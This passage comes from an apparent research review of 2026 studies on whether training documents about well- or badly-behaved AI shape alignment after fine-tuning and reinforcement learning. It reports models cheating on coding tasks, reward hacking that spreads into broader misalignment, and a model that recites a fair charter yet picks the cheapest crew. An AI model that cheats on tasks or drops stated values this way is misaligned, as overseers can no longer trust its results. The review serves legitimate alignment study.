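Reading documents about good AI only near the end of training worked almost as well as reading them throughout. After post-training, models that had read them throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2 percent of the time. Models that had read 500 million tokens of them in the last 1 percent of training, roughly a tenth as much text, chose badly 15.2 percent of the time.

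### What survives reasoning training

Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and their models were too small for realistic tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to address both limitations. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of the reasoning model o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the documents about good AI and another on the same amount about bad AI, while a third received no midtraining. They then trained all three with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, code and other questions, without safety training that might have hidden a difference.

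On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In tests with realistic conversations, the model trained on text about good AI and the one trained on text about bad AI usually scored similarly, and both did as well as the third model or better. On tasks where the models acted as agents, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, they did not differ significantly on average.

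The conversation results suggest that the subject of the documents mattered more than how the AI in them behaved. OpenAI proposes that training on documents about alignment failures makes the topic more prominent for the model, which could help it learn good behavior later. If so, the cause is again a category of documents, but a broader one than stories about well-behaved AI. The amount of added text was also small, and the effects might last longer if developers added the documents earlier.

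In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that introducing an assistant's comments earlier in pretraining can be better than adding them only at the end. They inserted short comments into about 10 percent of their pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant judges the preceding text by a written set of principles. The comments totaled about 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55 percent of the corpus. One model was trained on them throughout pretraining and another was trained on the same comments only in the final stage. Both models then received the same fine-tuning.

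On moral dilemmas unlike those in training, a 3-billion-parameter model with early comments chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than one with late comments. Both were trained on 500 billion tokens. For models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points. The benefit of early exposure may therefore grow with scale, but two pairs of models with one run each can't establish a trend, and model size and the amount of training text changed together.

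Late comments were enough to protect the models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around their refusals. Together with the results of Tice and colleagues, this suggests that models can learn behavior close to what late text describes, but may need longer exposure to learn values that carry over to new situations. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The effect of the early comments on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. The benefit appeared when the fine-tuning examples were written in the same voice as the comments, and mostly disappeared with ordinary fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues also removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular principle. A model without the early comments then never cited it, while the model with them still cited it 21 percent as often as usual, and could only have learned about it from those comments.

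### When later examples conflict with earlier documents

In all these experiments, post-training was neutral toward the documents or agreed with them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested post-training that conflicts with them. In its invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

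When the two motives later called for different crews, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, then given the same fine-tuning, chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. Because the fine-tuning examples favored neither motive, the documents must have determined which one each model adopted.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with ones where the cheaper crew was the right answer. The first model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, although it could still recite the rules and its answers still expressed a preference for them over profit. In the terms of the shutdown example, the documents had made a charter-following reply available, but a small number of fine-tuning examples selected the other one. The cause of selection can therefore be concentrated in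 a few examples, and those examples may come from outside pretraining.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the documents. In a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

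Descriptions alone were less effective than worked examples. In another test, the fine-tuning examples required only five of the charter's seven rules. Training on documents about the charter before fine-tuning raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent. The gain shrank when plain descriptions replaced the documents that showed those two rules in use. Cook and colleagues' results for code also suggest that examples work better than descriptions.

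Anthropic researchers trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents about how it should behave and why, then fine-tuned it on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples. In tests of harmful behavior by AI agents, the combination did better than fine-tuning alone at every number of examples they tried. This is compatible with the result for the charter, because the documents and the examples had the same aim.

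Even a belief that a model holds firmly may not affect how it generalizes. *Reward hacking* means getting a reward by cheating on a task, and models that learn to do it can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used synthetic documents to convince a model that such cheating is compatible with good behavior. The model defended this belief in debates and under hostile prompting, but it still became misaligned after learning to cheat. Stating the same idea in the prompt during reinforcement learning did reduce the misalignment.

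A toy experiment suggests that pretraining can determine how far bad behavior spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of a "misaligned" version of several tasks a small model saw in pretraining. The researchers then trained the model on the good version for 3,000 steps and on the misaligned version of a single task for 8 steps. For tasks that were harder to learn, the bad behavior seemed to spread to other areas only if the model had seen it in pretraining. Repeating this with natural language would mean pretraining many large models, which the researchers consider too expensive.
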